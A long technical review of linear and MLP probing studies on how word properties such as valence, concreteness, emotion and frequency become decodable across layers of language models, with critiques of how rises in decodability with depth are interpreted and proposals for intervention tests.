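Tikhomirova and Wulff chose 9,966 English words so that as many as possible had values on all 58 norms. This keeps differences between norms from arising merely because the norms cover different words. Five of their models are encoders, such as BERT Large and RoBERTa Large, with 24 layers and at most 570 million parameters. The other five are decoders with 24 to 64 layers and 14 to 32 billion parameters. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from size or training as well as architecture.

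They obtained a vector for each word in three ways:

- **Isolated:** The model receives only the word.
- **Template:** The model receives the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" with the word filled in.
- **Averaged:** The model receives 50 randomly chosen web sentences that contain the word, and the researchers average the word's hidden states over them.

In all three cases, the researchers read the states at the word's own tokens. For each combination of norm, model, layer and method, they drew 4,000 words at random and trained ridge probes with five-fold cross-validation. They repeated this ten times, which gave 50 scores for each of the more than 60,000 combinations.

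Context helped for every norm, raising median selectivity by 0.112 and median R² by 0.106 over isolated words. Averaging over sentences worked somewhat better than the template, though Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference justifies the extra computation. The template worked even in decoders, which read only from left to right. The same seven words precede every word on the list, so they can't provide information about a particular word and must instead change how the model processes it. The 50 sentences do provide such information, since each state also reflects the words before it. Some of the advantage of averaging may therefore come from the sentences rather than from what the model learned about the word.

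Context also made the profiles flatter, with selectivity staying at 80 to 90% of its maximum over large parts of the network. Profiles for isolated words varied more and peaked later, so a researcher who tests words in isolation would place the same norms deeper in the same model. Reporting only the best layer would suggest a more precise location than the flat profiles justify.

The last layer did not have the highest selectivity for any combination of model and norm. The table shows how the last fifth of the layers performed. If the best layers were spread evenly, this fifth would contain 20% of them.

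| Models | Best layers in the last fifth, by selectivity | Best layers in the last fifth, by R² | Average loss of selectivity | Average loss of R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoders | 0.86% | 0.52% | 0.070 | 0.051 |
| Encoders | 7.41% | 29.66% | 0.054 | 0.027 |

The percentages correspond to 5 and 3 of 580 best layers for the decoders, and to 43 and 172 of 580 for the encoders. Five models and 58 norms make 290 combinations, half of 580, so Tikhomirova and Wulff probably pooled the two methods that provide context.

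The result is clear for decoders by both R² and selectivity, but for encoders it depends on the measure. By R², the last fifth of an encoder's layers contains more than a fifth of the best layers, and the average loss is small. Selectivity is higher where a probe overfits more, so late encoder layers may score poorly on it partly because probes overfit less there. R² is therefore the safer guide for encoders, and it gives little reason to avoid their late layers.

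RoBERTa Large has a broad profile of decodability across layers, while Qwen3-32B has a sharp peak in the middle. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that the spread of a profile depends more on the individual model than on whether it is an encoder or a decoder.

### The order of the norms

The order in which norms appear across layers is more consistent between models. Word frequency and other measures of usage have an early centre of mass, while valence, concreteness and social meaning have later ones. An early position for frequency is plausible because rare words tend to split into more tokens, and those tokens appear less often in training. Both can affect the initial vectors.

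To measure agreement between models, Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the 58 norms by centre of mass in each model and correlated the ranks for every pair. With averaged sentences, all the correlations were above 0.30, and some between models of the same architecture exceeded 0.70. The agreement remained when they left out the 16 norms that come from counting words in texts. With isolated words, the correlations were noisier.

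However, a correlation of 0.30 is weak. Its standard error would be about 0.13 if the 58 norms were independent, but many aren't. Ten measure word frequency in different collections of text, and another ten measure how quickly or accurately people recognise words. The correlations above 0.70 are much stronger evidence of a common order.

This order is probably more reliable than the exact positions. Shuffled ratings should produce about the same R² at a given layer for every norm, so overfitting raises every norm's selectivity there by a similar amount. It can still shift the positions of weakly decodable norms more than others, because it makes up a larger part of their selectivity.

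The order is also relative. Valence can come later than frequency and still be easiest to decode in the middle of the network, with a decline afterward, which is the pattern most decoders show.

### Concreteness

*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) reports layer-by-layer results for a single norm, concreteness, on four tasks of varying difficulty. The easiest task is to separate very abstract words from very concrete ones. The other three require finer distinctions at the abstract end, in the middle and at the concrete end of the scale. In several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, linear probes could already separate the extremes in early layers. Among the finer distinctions, those in the middle of the scale were the easiest and those at the abstract end the hardest. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and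 then declined.

Easy labels can hide such a peak. Suppose that a probe's scores for two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. With the best cut-off, the probe is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the following invented example, the distance between the extremes is always five times the distance between the finer classes:

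| Layer | d, extremes | Accuracy, extremes | d, fine distinction | Accuracy, fine distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 69.1% |
| Middle | 6 | 99.9% | 1.2 | 72.6% |
| Last | 4 | 97.7% | 0.8 | 65.5% |

The distances rise and fall by the same proportion in both tasks, but accuracy on the extremes is so high that it can barely change. The expected number of errors on 120 test words is about one at the early layer, zero in the middle and three at the end, which would be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

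The concreteness of a word can also depend on its sentence. A window is a physical object in a house but not in "window of opportunity". Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, studied this in four decoders with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They took 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, each containing a noun with a known concreteness rating, and prompted each model to say how concrete the noun was in that sentence. They trained an MLP probe on the last token of the prompt to predict the noun's rating. For comparison, they used the same prompt without the sentence.

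Without the sentence, the probe's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.98 in all four models, and the correlation stayed high from the earliest layers to the last. With the sentence, the best correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92, and the correlation peaked early and then declined.

Ghosh and Jiang attribute the decline to the labels, which come from people rating the nouns in isolation. As a model takes more account of the sentence, its states should match those ratings less well. A decline can therefore mean that a model is representing something more specific than the rating. To support this explanation, they had GPT-5.1 write 600 pairs of sentences that use the same noun literally and figuratively. Two people checked the sentences, and Ghosh and Jiang used a random 500 of the 572 pairs that passed. From layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, the probe predicted higher concreteness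 than the noun's rating for literal uses and lower concreteness for figurative ones.

The profile without the sentence may be flat simply because the probe memorized the nouns' ratings. The same noun could occur in up to 20 sentences. If Ghosh and Jiang split the data by sentence and not by noun, removing the sentence made some test prompts identical to training prompts. The probe could then reproduce a memorized rating at any layer where the noun is identifiable.

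They also looked for a single direction that separates concrete from abstract uses in every layer. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for nouns rated 2 or lower from the average for nouns rated 4 or higher, then used singular value decomposition to extract the main direction these differences share. On the 500 pairs, this direction reached an AUC of about 0.90 from the middle layers to the end. Concreteness thus seems to become decodable in earlier layers with an MLP than with a single shared direction. But large differences dominate this kind of decomposition, and hidden states usually grow in magnitude with depth. Unless the researchers rescaled the differences first, the shared direction mostly reflects the later layers and should work best there.

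### Sentiment and emotion

The sentiment of a review is similar to the valence of a word, so studies of whole texts are also relevant. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed three Llama models with up to eight billion parameters, using film reviews labelled positive or negative and short texts labelled with one of six emotions. They tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of combining a text's hidden states into one vector, and concluded that sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers and emotion in the early ones.

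The best layer depends heavily on how the token states are combined. For emotion in the 8B model, the best layer was 4 when the probe used only the last token's state. When the probe used the average, maximum and minimum over all the tokens, joined together, the best layer was 0 and accuracy rose from 69% to 87%. At that depth the model has barely begun to combine words, so the probe was probably recognising emotional vocabulary.

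Small differences can also decide which layer is best. For one set of reviews, the two highest scores in the 8B model were 96.05% at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of one review out of 1,821 in the test set. In the 3B model, layer 5 classified three more reviews correctly than layer 12. Di Palma and colleagues also compared up to about 2,300 combinations of classifier, method and layer on the 8B model's test set, and the highest of so many scores is partly luck. Their best layers with the last token can be fairly described as "the middle layers", but some of their highest overall scores came from much earlier layers.

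Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used far more data, about 400,000 Reddit comments and similar texts. A Qwen model assigned each to one of six emotions or "neutral". They trained MLP probes on the last token at five depths, with the following accuracies in percent:

| Relative depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| 25% | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| 50% | 72.1 | 77.6 |
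| 75% | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| 100% | 78.8 | 76.7 |

Zhang and Zhong conclude that the emotional signal peaks in the middle of the network, but Qwen scores highest at three quarters of the depth, and both models lose only about one point between their peak and the last layer. With roughly 21,000 test items, that loss is probably more than sampling error, but it hardly matters for most purposes. The scores at 0% depth are at chance because the last token belongs to the chat format and has the same initial vector for every text, so they don't measure how much a probe could learn from the words' initial vectors.

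Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found no decline in the later layers. They gave ten models descriptions of events and asked which of 13 emotions the writer had felt. Linear probes on the last token improved up to the middle layers, such as layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, and then stayed about the same. But the study included only descriptions for which the model's answer matched the writer's. The model computes its answer from the last token's final state, essentially by taking weighted sums, so a linear classifier that labels all these descriptions correctly must exist at the last layer. This selection makes a decline there unlikely.

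Not every late peak comes from such a selection. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that sentiment and toxicity consolidate in later layers of Gemma-2-2B, while truthfulness is represented most strongly in the middle layers. Even within one model, different properties can be easiest to decode at different depths.

### How the prompt moves the peak

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tried to resolve the disagreement between Di Palma and colleagues, who found emotion in early layers, and Tak and colleagues, who found it in the middle. They took the emotion data from both studies and trained the same logistic probe on the last token, but varied the prompt. They used the text alone, the text with an instruction to identify the emotion, and the text with that instruction and a few solved examples. They also tested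 a longer version of the instruction that matched the length of the prompt with examples. The table shows accuracies in percent for six emotions in Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31.

| Texts | Prompt | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 9 | Layer 16 | Layer 26 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | No instruction | 49 | 57 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| Tweets | Instruction | 44 | 61 | 61 | 73 | 81 | 79 |
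| Tweets | Long instruction | 48 | 57 | 58 | 54 | 53 | 56 |
| Tweets | Instruction and examples | 43 | 61 | 67 | 74 | 78 | 75 |
| Event descriptions | No instruction | 36 | 64 | 71 | 73 | 70 | 72 |
| Event descriptions | Instruction | 31 | 66 | 70 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Event descriptions | Instruction and examples | 29 | 65 | 77 | 82 | 81 | 80 |

The tweets come from the data set in which Di Palma and colleagues found early peaks. Without an instruction, accuracy is highest between layers 3 and 7 and then falls slightly. With the short instruction, accuracy keeps rising until layer 25. Adding the instruction therefore moves the best layer by about two thirds of the network, with the same model, texts and type of probe. On the event descriptions that Tak and colleagues used, accuracy with the instruction rises until the middle layers and then levels off, as they reported.

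Maheswaran and Desarkar explain this by what the model has to predict next. If the prompt asks for the emotion, information about it is useful until the last layer. Otherwise, later layers can replace it with information that helps predict some other continuation. The long instruction complicates this explanation because it has the same purpose as the short one, but its profile on the tweets is almost the same as with no instruction. Perhaps the additional text changed which continuation the model predicted, in which case the exact wording and the end of the prompt would matter as well as the request.

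They also tested whether the same direction works for different kinds of text. For each emotion and layer, they computed a direction from one set of texts written by a language model, using a prompt that asks for the emotion. They then applied it to pairs of texts from the other sets, where only one text in each pair expressed the emotion. At its best layer, the direction identified the right text in 75.5% to 97% of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 74.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-9B, depending on the emotion and the texts. The best layers were all in the second half of the network, between layers 19 and 31 in Llama. Researchers looking for a direction that transfers between data sets may therefore find it deeper in the network than those who train a new probe for each data set.

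### Are deeper layers better?

In all of these studies, as in Yuan and colleagues' work, decodability rises in the first part of the network, but the results differ after that. The table compares where researchers read the hidden states, whether they asked for the property in the prompt, and how decodability changed after the middle layers.

| Study | Hidden state | Does the prompt ask for the property? | After the middle layers |
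|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhomirova and Wulff, decoders | The word's own tokens | No | Falls |
| Zhang and Zhong | End of the prompt | No | Llama falls slightly; Qwen rises, then falls slightly |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar, tweets | End of the prompt | No | Falls slightly |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar, tweets | End of the prompt | Yes, briefly | Rises, then falls slightly |
| Tak and colleagues | End of the prompt | Yes | Stays flat |
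| Ghosh and Jiang, with sentence | End of the prompt | Yes | Falls |
| Yuan and colleagues, English | Probably the end of the prompt | Yes | Stays close to 100% |

Token position and prompt probably explain much of the disagreement. At the word's own position, a decoder predicts the next token, which may have little to do with the word's valence. At the end of a prompt that asks for "positive" or "negative", the correct next token depends on valence. Ghosh and Jiang's falling profile is an exception, but they prompted the model to consider a sentence that their labels did not take into account.

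The labels are another likely cause. Yuan and colleagues' probe had only two classes to distinguish and was already near its ceiling at layer 30 in English, so their valence profile can't show whether the distinction becomes clearer or less clear in the remaining 50 layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff predicted ratings, which leaves room for the score to change. Some of Yuan and colleagues' scores that were below the ceiling did fall, such as those for valence under the Dutch persona.

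Their MLP probe may have flattened the profiles further, because it can still decode a property that has become harder for a linear probe to extract. They also measured only every tenth layer, which is too coarse to locate the early rise but should still show a decline as broad as the one in Tikhomirova and Wulff's decoders. Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation, since Llama-3.3-70B is more than twice as large as any model in the other studies.

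One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could give Llama-3.3-70B the English valence prompt and train ridge probes on the original ratings at all 80 layers, both at the word's last token and at the end of the prompt. If token position is responsible, decodability at the word's last token should peak in the middle layers and then fall, while decodability at the end of the prompt should stay high. If both fall, the two-class labels or the MLP probe had hidden the decline. Researchers could tell which by also training linear and MLP probes on the two-class labels.

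## What a rise in decodability with depth can mean

When probe accuracy rises with depth, it is tempting to conclude that the model works out the property layer by layer. Yuan and colleagues treat their curves in this way, as a guide to the layers most involved in storing psycholinguistic information. The argument has four steps:

1. A probe predicts the property better from deeper layers than from early ones.
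2. The improvement reflects something that the layers compute.
3. What they compute is the psycholinguistic property.
4. Deeper layers therefore hold the model's knowledge of that property.

In English, measured decodability clearly rises between layers 1 and 10 of Llama. The cause of the rise was not measured, and several quite different processes could have produced it.

### Information cannot grow from layer to layer

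A layer has nothing to work with except the hidden states from the layer before. Alain and Bengio point out that the data-processing inequality therefore applies. If C depends on A only through B, then

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B)

so no processing of B can add information about A. In a language model, let A be a word's label and X(ℓ) the hidden states at all positions after layer ℓ. The inequality becomes

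I(label; X(ℓ)) ≤ I(label; X(ℓ−1))

Layer 30 can't contain information about a word's valence that layer 29 lacked.

Layers almost never lose information, although the inequality would allow it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token of a standard decoder, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a state. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states of a single layer, one token at a time, by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. The exceptions are special cases, such as a model in which someone has given two tokens the same initial vector.

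A plot of information against depth would therefore be flat. The rise that Yuan and colleagues measured must come from a change in how easily the probe can decode the property, or in where the property is encoded.

Decodability can rise with depth because later layers make information easier to extract, even if they add none. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photo of a lion next to a printout of raw image data. The printout contains more information, but only the photo would help a person escape in time. Decodability can also rise at a single position because attention moves information from one position to another. The data processing inequality allows this because it applies to all positions together.

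The inequality also doesn't reflect knowledge stored in the model's weights. The word "grief" already determines its own rating, so a layer that marks it as negative adds no information about the label. The layer still supplies useful knowledge about the word, as a dictionary does. Step 2 can therefore be true, but a rise in decodability alone doesn't establish it.

### How a layer can make a property readable

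In the earlier example, a word is positive when the two entries of its hidden state have the same sign. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem, which no linear probe can solve. Now suppose the hidden state has a third entry, which is empty at first, and the next layer writes the product of the other two into it.

| Word | Label | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | positive | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
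| gift | positive | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| grief | negative | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| worm | negative | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |

Before the layer, logistic regression trained on these words gives each of them a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, the weights (0, 0, 1) separate the classes perfectly. The states contain one bit about the label in both cases. A feed-forward network can easily write the new entry, because

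max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂) − 1

equals 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ.

The layer has computed something, as step 2 requires, by comparing two signs. It is less clear whether it has computed valence, as step 3 requires, because the result just happens to match the valence labels of four words.

An MLP probe could make the same comparison itself, so its accuracy could already be perfect before the layer. If a linear probe improves with depth and an MLP probe doesn't, the layers are probably making the property easier to read. Yuan and colleagues used only an MLP, so a step this simple should barely show in their curves.

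Linear decodability can also rise with depth without any learning. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) derives conditions under which random nonlinear layers are likely to make two classes easier to separate linearly, especially when the layers are wide or numerous. Alain and Bengio found that, in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, a linear probe's error fell from 8% on the input to 2% on the random layers, with most of the drop at the first nonlinear step.

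### When every prompt ends in the same words

Yuan and colleagues' English valence prompt places a fixed request for a one-word answer after the word. Suppose the probe reads the last token of the prompt, at position T. This token has the same initial vector for every word, so accuracy starts at chance regardless of what the model has learned about the words.

Attention then has to bring in information about the word, either directly or through a position in between. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) intervened on punctuation tokens to test whether they collect information in this way. In several layers of GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient to preserve the model's performance, but the results differed greatly between models. The full stop after the word might play this role in the valence prompt.

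A rise at T thus shows that attention carries information about the word to T. The rise would occur even if a probe could already easily read the word's valence from its initial vector and the layers only copied that information. Abdelwahab and colleagues expected this effect when they probed the last token of short texts for abstract concepts such as ambition. Accuracy was close to 50% before the first layer, where the probe's input is only the last token's initial vector, and well above 50% in later layers.

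Low decodability in early layers is more informative when no single token could contain the property. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts how many tokens a model has yet to write in its answer to a maths problem. The probe's error was high in early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network and then levelled off. The remaining length is hard to predict from the current token alone, so the layers must combine information from the text. According to the paper, which layers are most informative depends on the setup, because an earlier study found different ones.

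The token-position effect is only one possible explanation of the curves for Llama, since Yuan and colleagues don't report which position they used. The curve for shape fits this explanation well. A single consonant is enough to predict the label, and probes can often recover letters from initial vectors, so accuracy at layer 1 should have been far higher than 0.59 if Yuan and colleagues had taken vectors from the pseudoword's own tokens.

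### When the model prepares its answer

Probes often do well in late layers for a reason that has to do with the output. To choose between "positive" and "negative", a language model compares two weighted sums of its final hidden state at the end of the prompt. Let u₊ and u₋ be the weights for the two answers and h the final state after the last rescaling. The model prefers "positive" when

(u₊ − u₋) · h > 0

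This linear probe needs no training. Llama's English valence answers matched the labels 99.2% of the time, so the probe is about 99.2% accurate. If Yuan and colleagues applied their trained probe at the end of the prompt, its score of more than 0.99 at layer 80 adds nothing to what the answers already show.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tested whether a linear output step shapes the hidden states in this way. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20%. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. A linear output step, unlike an MLP, requires whatever determines the answer to be linearly readable by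 the last layer.

The idea that deeper layers should be better also comes partly from networks trained on the same labels the probe predicts. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% in the last block. Training pushes such a network to make the classes linearly separable by its last layer. Language models aren't trained specifically on valence ratings, but a prompt that asks for valence temporarily requires something similar of the model.

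Researchers can apply the direction u₊ − u₋ to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, to find out when the answer appears in its final form. If a valence probe works at layer 10 but this direction works only at layer 50, the signal at layer 10 is not yet the answer in its final form.

Answer preparation can't be the whole explanation for shape. Llama's answers matched only 70.5% of the shape labels, and a probe using only the chosen answer could do no better. The strength of the model's preference might contain more information, though. For example, if Llama generally favoured "round" but did so less strongly for spiky pseudowords, a probe with a different cut-off would be more accurate than the answers.

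Probes can also detect concepts that have little to do with the next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports an experiment on toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers removed internal features that contributed to the toxicity probe but not to the predicted token, the probe's average score dropped from 102.5 to 41.3 and the predicted token never changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the token changed it every time and hardly affected the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. The concept wasn't the requested answer in these prompts, but it is in Yuan and colleagues' prompts, so the two sets of features might overlap much more in Llama.

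### Ceilings, scale and geometry

The shape probe's accuracy in English is already 0.99 at layer 10, so it can barely rise over the remaining 70 layers.

A high plateau doesn't show that the later layers contribute anything either. Each layer adds to the running sum, so a probe at layer 60 can still read what layer 5 wrote. If layers 11 to 80 did no processing of shape and left the relevant direction alone, accuracy could stay at 0.99 to the end. This is a problem for step 4, because a deep layer can contain a property just by passing it on.

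Some studies summarise a curve by its onset. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of how moral distinctions become decodable during training, defines onset as the first layer with an accuracy of at least 0.6. By this rule, the onset for shape in English would be layer 10, the first measured layer to reach 0.6. But accuracy at layer 1 was 0.59, so one more correct answer could have moved the onset to layer 1.

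Changes in the size of the hidden states can also make a curve rise. Suppose every entry at a later layer is c times larger and nothing else changes. A ridge probe can then make the same predictions with weights c times smaller, which divides the penalty on them by c². This has the same effect as lowering the penalty coefficient at that layer from λ to λ/c².

The effect can be large. Let a single entry x predict the rating perfectly, with both centred on zero, so that y = βx. The ridge probe learns the weight

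w = β · Σx² / (Σx² + λ)

If Σx² and λ are both 1,000, the weight is half the right size, and R² is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. If later layers only multiply x by three, Σx² becomes 9,000, the weight is 90% of the right size, and R² rises to 0.99.

Hidden states tend to spread out with depth. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, even the smallest distances between last-token states grew from layer to layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff took their states after normalisation, which should limit the effect of this spread. Yuan and colleagues mention neither rescaling nor a penalty on the weights. Even without a penalty, an MLP can take longer to train on small inputs, and they trained for 200 epochs at every layer.

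The distribution of hidden states also changes with depth. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 models and found that in some, one or two dimensions account for almost all the variation in the middle layers. In such a layer, a few huge entries can dominate an unscaled probe. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that intrinsic dimension, a separate estimate of how many dimensions the states occupy, follows a similar profile over depth in different models. Similar decodability curves in several models could therefore reflect shared geometry instead of a shared way of computing the property. Researchers can reduce these effects by standardising every entry on the training words and choosing λ separately for each layer.

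### Token identity fades and returns

Step 4 often goes with the view that early layers process words and later layers process meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues tested this view in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026) by training linear probes to identify a token from its own hidden state at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts.

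Token identity was easy to decode in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It then became partly decodable again, before getting harder to decode near the end. Scores on standard tests of sentence meaning didn't rise in the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to decode. On several kinds of task, they improved at first, dipped in the middle and recovered in later layers.

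The researchers also compared sentences directly. Each test consisted of a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many words with the sentence but meant something else. A layer passed if its hidden states for the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the hidden state for the distractor. Failures were most common in the middle layers but occurred throughout the network. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that hidden states do not progress smoothly from words to meaning as depth increases.

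In a decoder, a token's position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and the earlier positions contain nothing about the token's identity beyond what the preceding text makes predictable. By the data-processing inequality, later layers can't restore information beyond that once the token's own state has lost it. If decodability falls and then recovers, the information must have stayed in the token's state throughout, except for what was predictable, in a form that the linear probe couldn't read. A fall in decodability is therefore no better evidence that information was lost than a rise is that information was added.

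Li and Subramani found a steadier decline for a related property, the word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*). Linear probes identified it with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers but much less accurately in late ones. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy fell less with MLP probes, which suggests that later layers store much of this information nonlinearly. Both types of probe identified grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, with 90 to 100% accuracy in nearly all layers and languages.

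These results matter for word ratings because a probe may rely partly on recognising words or closely related ones. Such a probe would lose accuracy in the middle layers even if the model's representation of valence did not change.

### The dispute over a processing pipeline

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) makes the best-known claim that layers follow a meaningful order. Older language software often worked in stages, from parts of speech through sentence structure to meaning. Tenney and colleagues probed BERT on eight tasks and found a similar order across its layers, with parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

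They didn't simply compare the best layers. For each layer ℓ, they trained a probe that could use this layer and all earlier ones, and calculated its gain Δ(ℓ) over the probe without layer ℓ. The expected layer is the average depth of these gains:

E = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summing over the layers ℓ = 1 to L

Suppose the score is 0.80 on the initial vectors, 0.88 with layer 1 added and 0.90 with layer 2 added, and then stays the same. The gains are 0.08 and 0.02, so the expected layer is 1.2. The expected layer doesn't count the initial 0.80, so it measures what the layers add better than raw accuracy does.

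Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and reported that individual sentences often did not follow the order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first classified Toronto as a place. They reclassified it as a team only after detecting its role in the sentence.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar order in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT. But the useful information was spread over many layers, and the paper advises against relying on a single best layer.

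Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, raised the more serious objection that the expected layer reflects how widely the gains are spread as well as where they occur. A task whose gains are spread evenly over BERT's 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, although no layer contributes more than any other. The expected layer correlated very strongly with the order of the pipeline (r = 0.93), but the tasks closest to meaning also had the most widely spread gains, so they would look late even without a late stage of processing. The largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive at best.

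They then trained their own probes on ten other tasks, with weights that showed which layers and tokens each probe relied on. The preferred layers varied between sentences and between random starting weights. The preferred tokens were much more stable; to identify tense, for example, the probes relied on the verb. Surface properties such as sentence length did appear in earlier layers than the rest, but grammar and meaning were hardly distinguishable by layer. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a probing study of analogies, cites the objection as a reason to be cautious about layer effects.

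Tikhomirova and Wulff offer the best defence of depth claims for word ratings. They found that their ten models share roughly the same order of norms across layers, with rare and unsystematic exceptions. The token-position effect can't easily explain this order, because they read every norm from the same states of the same words. A general change in scale can't easily explain it either, because it should affect all norms similarly.

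Niu and colleagues' objection still applies in part. The centre of mass that Tikhomirova and Wulff use also mixes location with spread, and it lies near the middle of the network for any flat profile. Valence could come later than frequency on this measure because its profile is flatter, even if later layers add nothing. Comparing gains would help to settle this. For now, the shared order gives more support to the claim that frequency tends to be readable before valence than to the claim that particular deep layers compute valence.

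### Tests of a claim about depth

Researchers who only need a good layer for a classifier can test every layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes such sweeps, which often cover token positions too, and treats probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability. Claims about what the layers compute need further tests.

The simplest check is to probe the word's own last token, where the word is present from the start. If accuracy at that token is already high in the first layers, and rises with depth only at the end of the prompt, the rise mostly reflects information moving from the word to the end of the prompt. A neutral prompt, such as a sentence that mentions the word without asking about it, removes the model's need to prepare an answer about valence. Researchers should change the position and the prompt separately, since changing both at once would leave the cause of any difference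 unclear.

Another approach is to measure what each layer adds. Kunz and Kuhlmann, in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, propose measures of the gain relative to the previous layer as an alternative to looking for the layer with the highest score. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and probes only the update,

Δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)

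which removes much of what earlier layers had already written. The researchers trained their probes on examples with one vocabulary, tested them on another, and then swapped the two. For valence, they could train on words for feelings and test on words for animals.

A successful probe on the update doesn't prove that the layer computed a property such as valence, because attention may have copied it from another position. Researchers could check by probing the attention output a and the feed-forward output f separately. The feed-forward network can't copy information from other positions, so if its output at the word's own position improved decodability beyond that of its input, that would be good evidence that the layer had made valence easier to read.

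Finally, the rise has to exceed that of an untrained model with the same prompts and token position.

The table shows what the main explanations predict if the original rise occurred at the end of a prompt that asks for the property.

| Explanation of the rise | At the word's own last token | With a neutral prompt | With states rescaled at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention carries the word forward | High from the start, with little rise | Rise remains, perhaps weaker | Rise remains |
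| Layers make the property easier to read | Also rises | Rise remains | Rise remains |
| The model prepares its answer | Need not rise | Accuracy falls in late layers | Rise remains |
| Larger states make the probe fit better | Also rises | Rise remains | Rise shrinks or disappears |

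## Whether the model uses what a probe can decode

A probe can separate round from spiky pseudowords almost perfectly using Llama's hidden states, but Llama's English answers match the labels only 70.5% of the time. Because a probe only observes the hidden states, it can't show what the model does with the distinction. To test for use, researchers change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output. By this test, a model uses valence at a given layer if changing only the valence information there changes the output. Changing only that information is hard, because most interventions alter more than one property.

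### Removing, swapping and steering

Suppose a linear probe has found a direction for valence, and v is a vector of length 1 in that direction. Researchers can remove the part of a hidden state h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

They can also swap h for the state that another input produces at the same layer and position, such as the state for "grief" in place of the state for "joy". The literature calls this activation patching. Or they can steer the model by adding a multiple of v:

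h′ = h + αv

In each case, the remaining layers then process the new state as usual.

The four-word example from earlier, with probe weights (1, 1) and b = −0.5, illustrates removal:

| Word | Label | Hidden state | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | positive | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| gift | positive | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| grief | negative | (1, −2) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| worm | negative | (−2, 1) | (−1.5, 1.5) |

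The probe now gives every word the same score, −0.5. No other linear probe can separate the classes either, because all four words lie on one line with the positive words in the middle. But an MLP probe or a later layer of the model still could, since the positive words are closer to zero. If the model's answers stay the same after removal, it may not use valence, or it may use the valence information that is left. It may also have used valence in an earlier layer, or have a copy at another token position. If the answers change, the cause could be another property that lay along the same direction, such as word frequency.

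Swapping in a state from another input doesn't require a direction, and the new state is one the model produces itself. But the states for "joy" and "grief" also differ in spelling and frequency, so a changed answer shows only that something in the state matters. Swapping the state at the end of the prompt after the last layer always gives the other input's answer, because the model computes its answer from that state alone.

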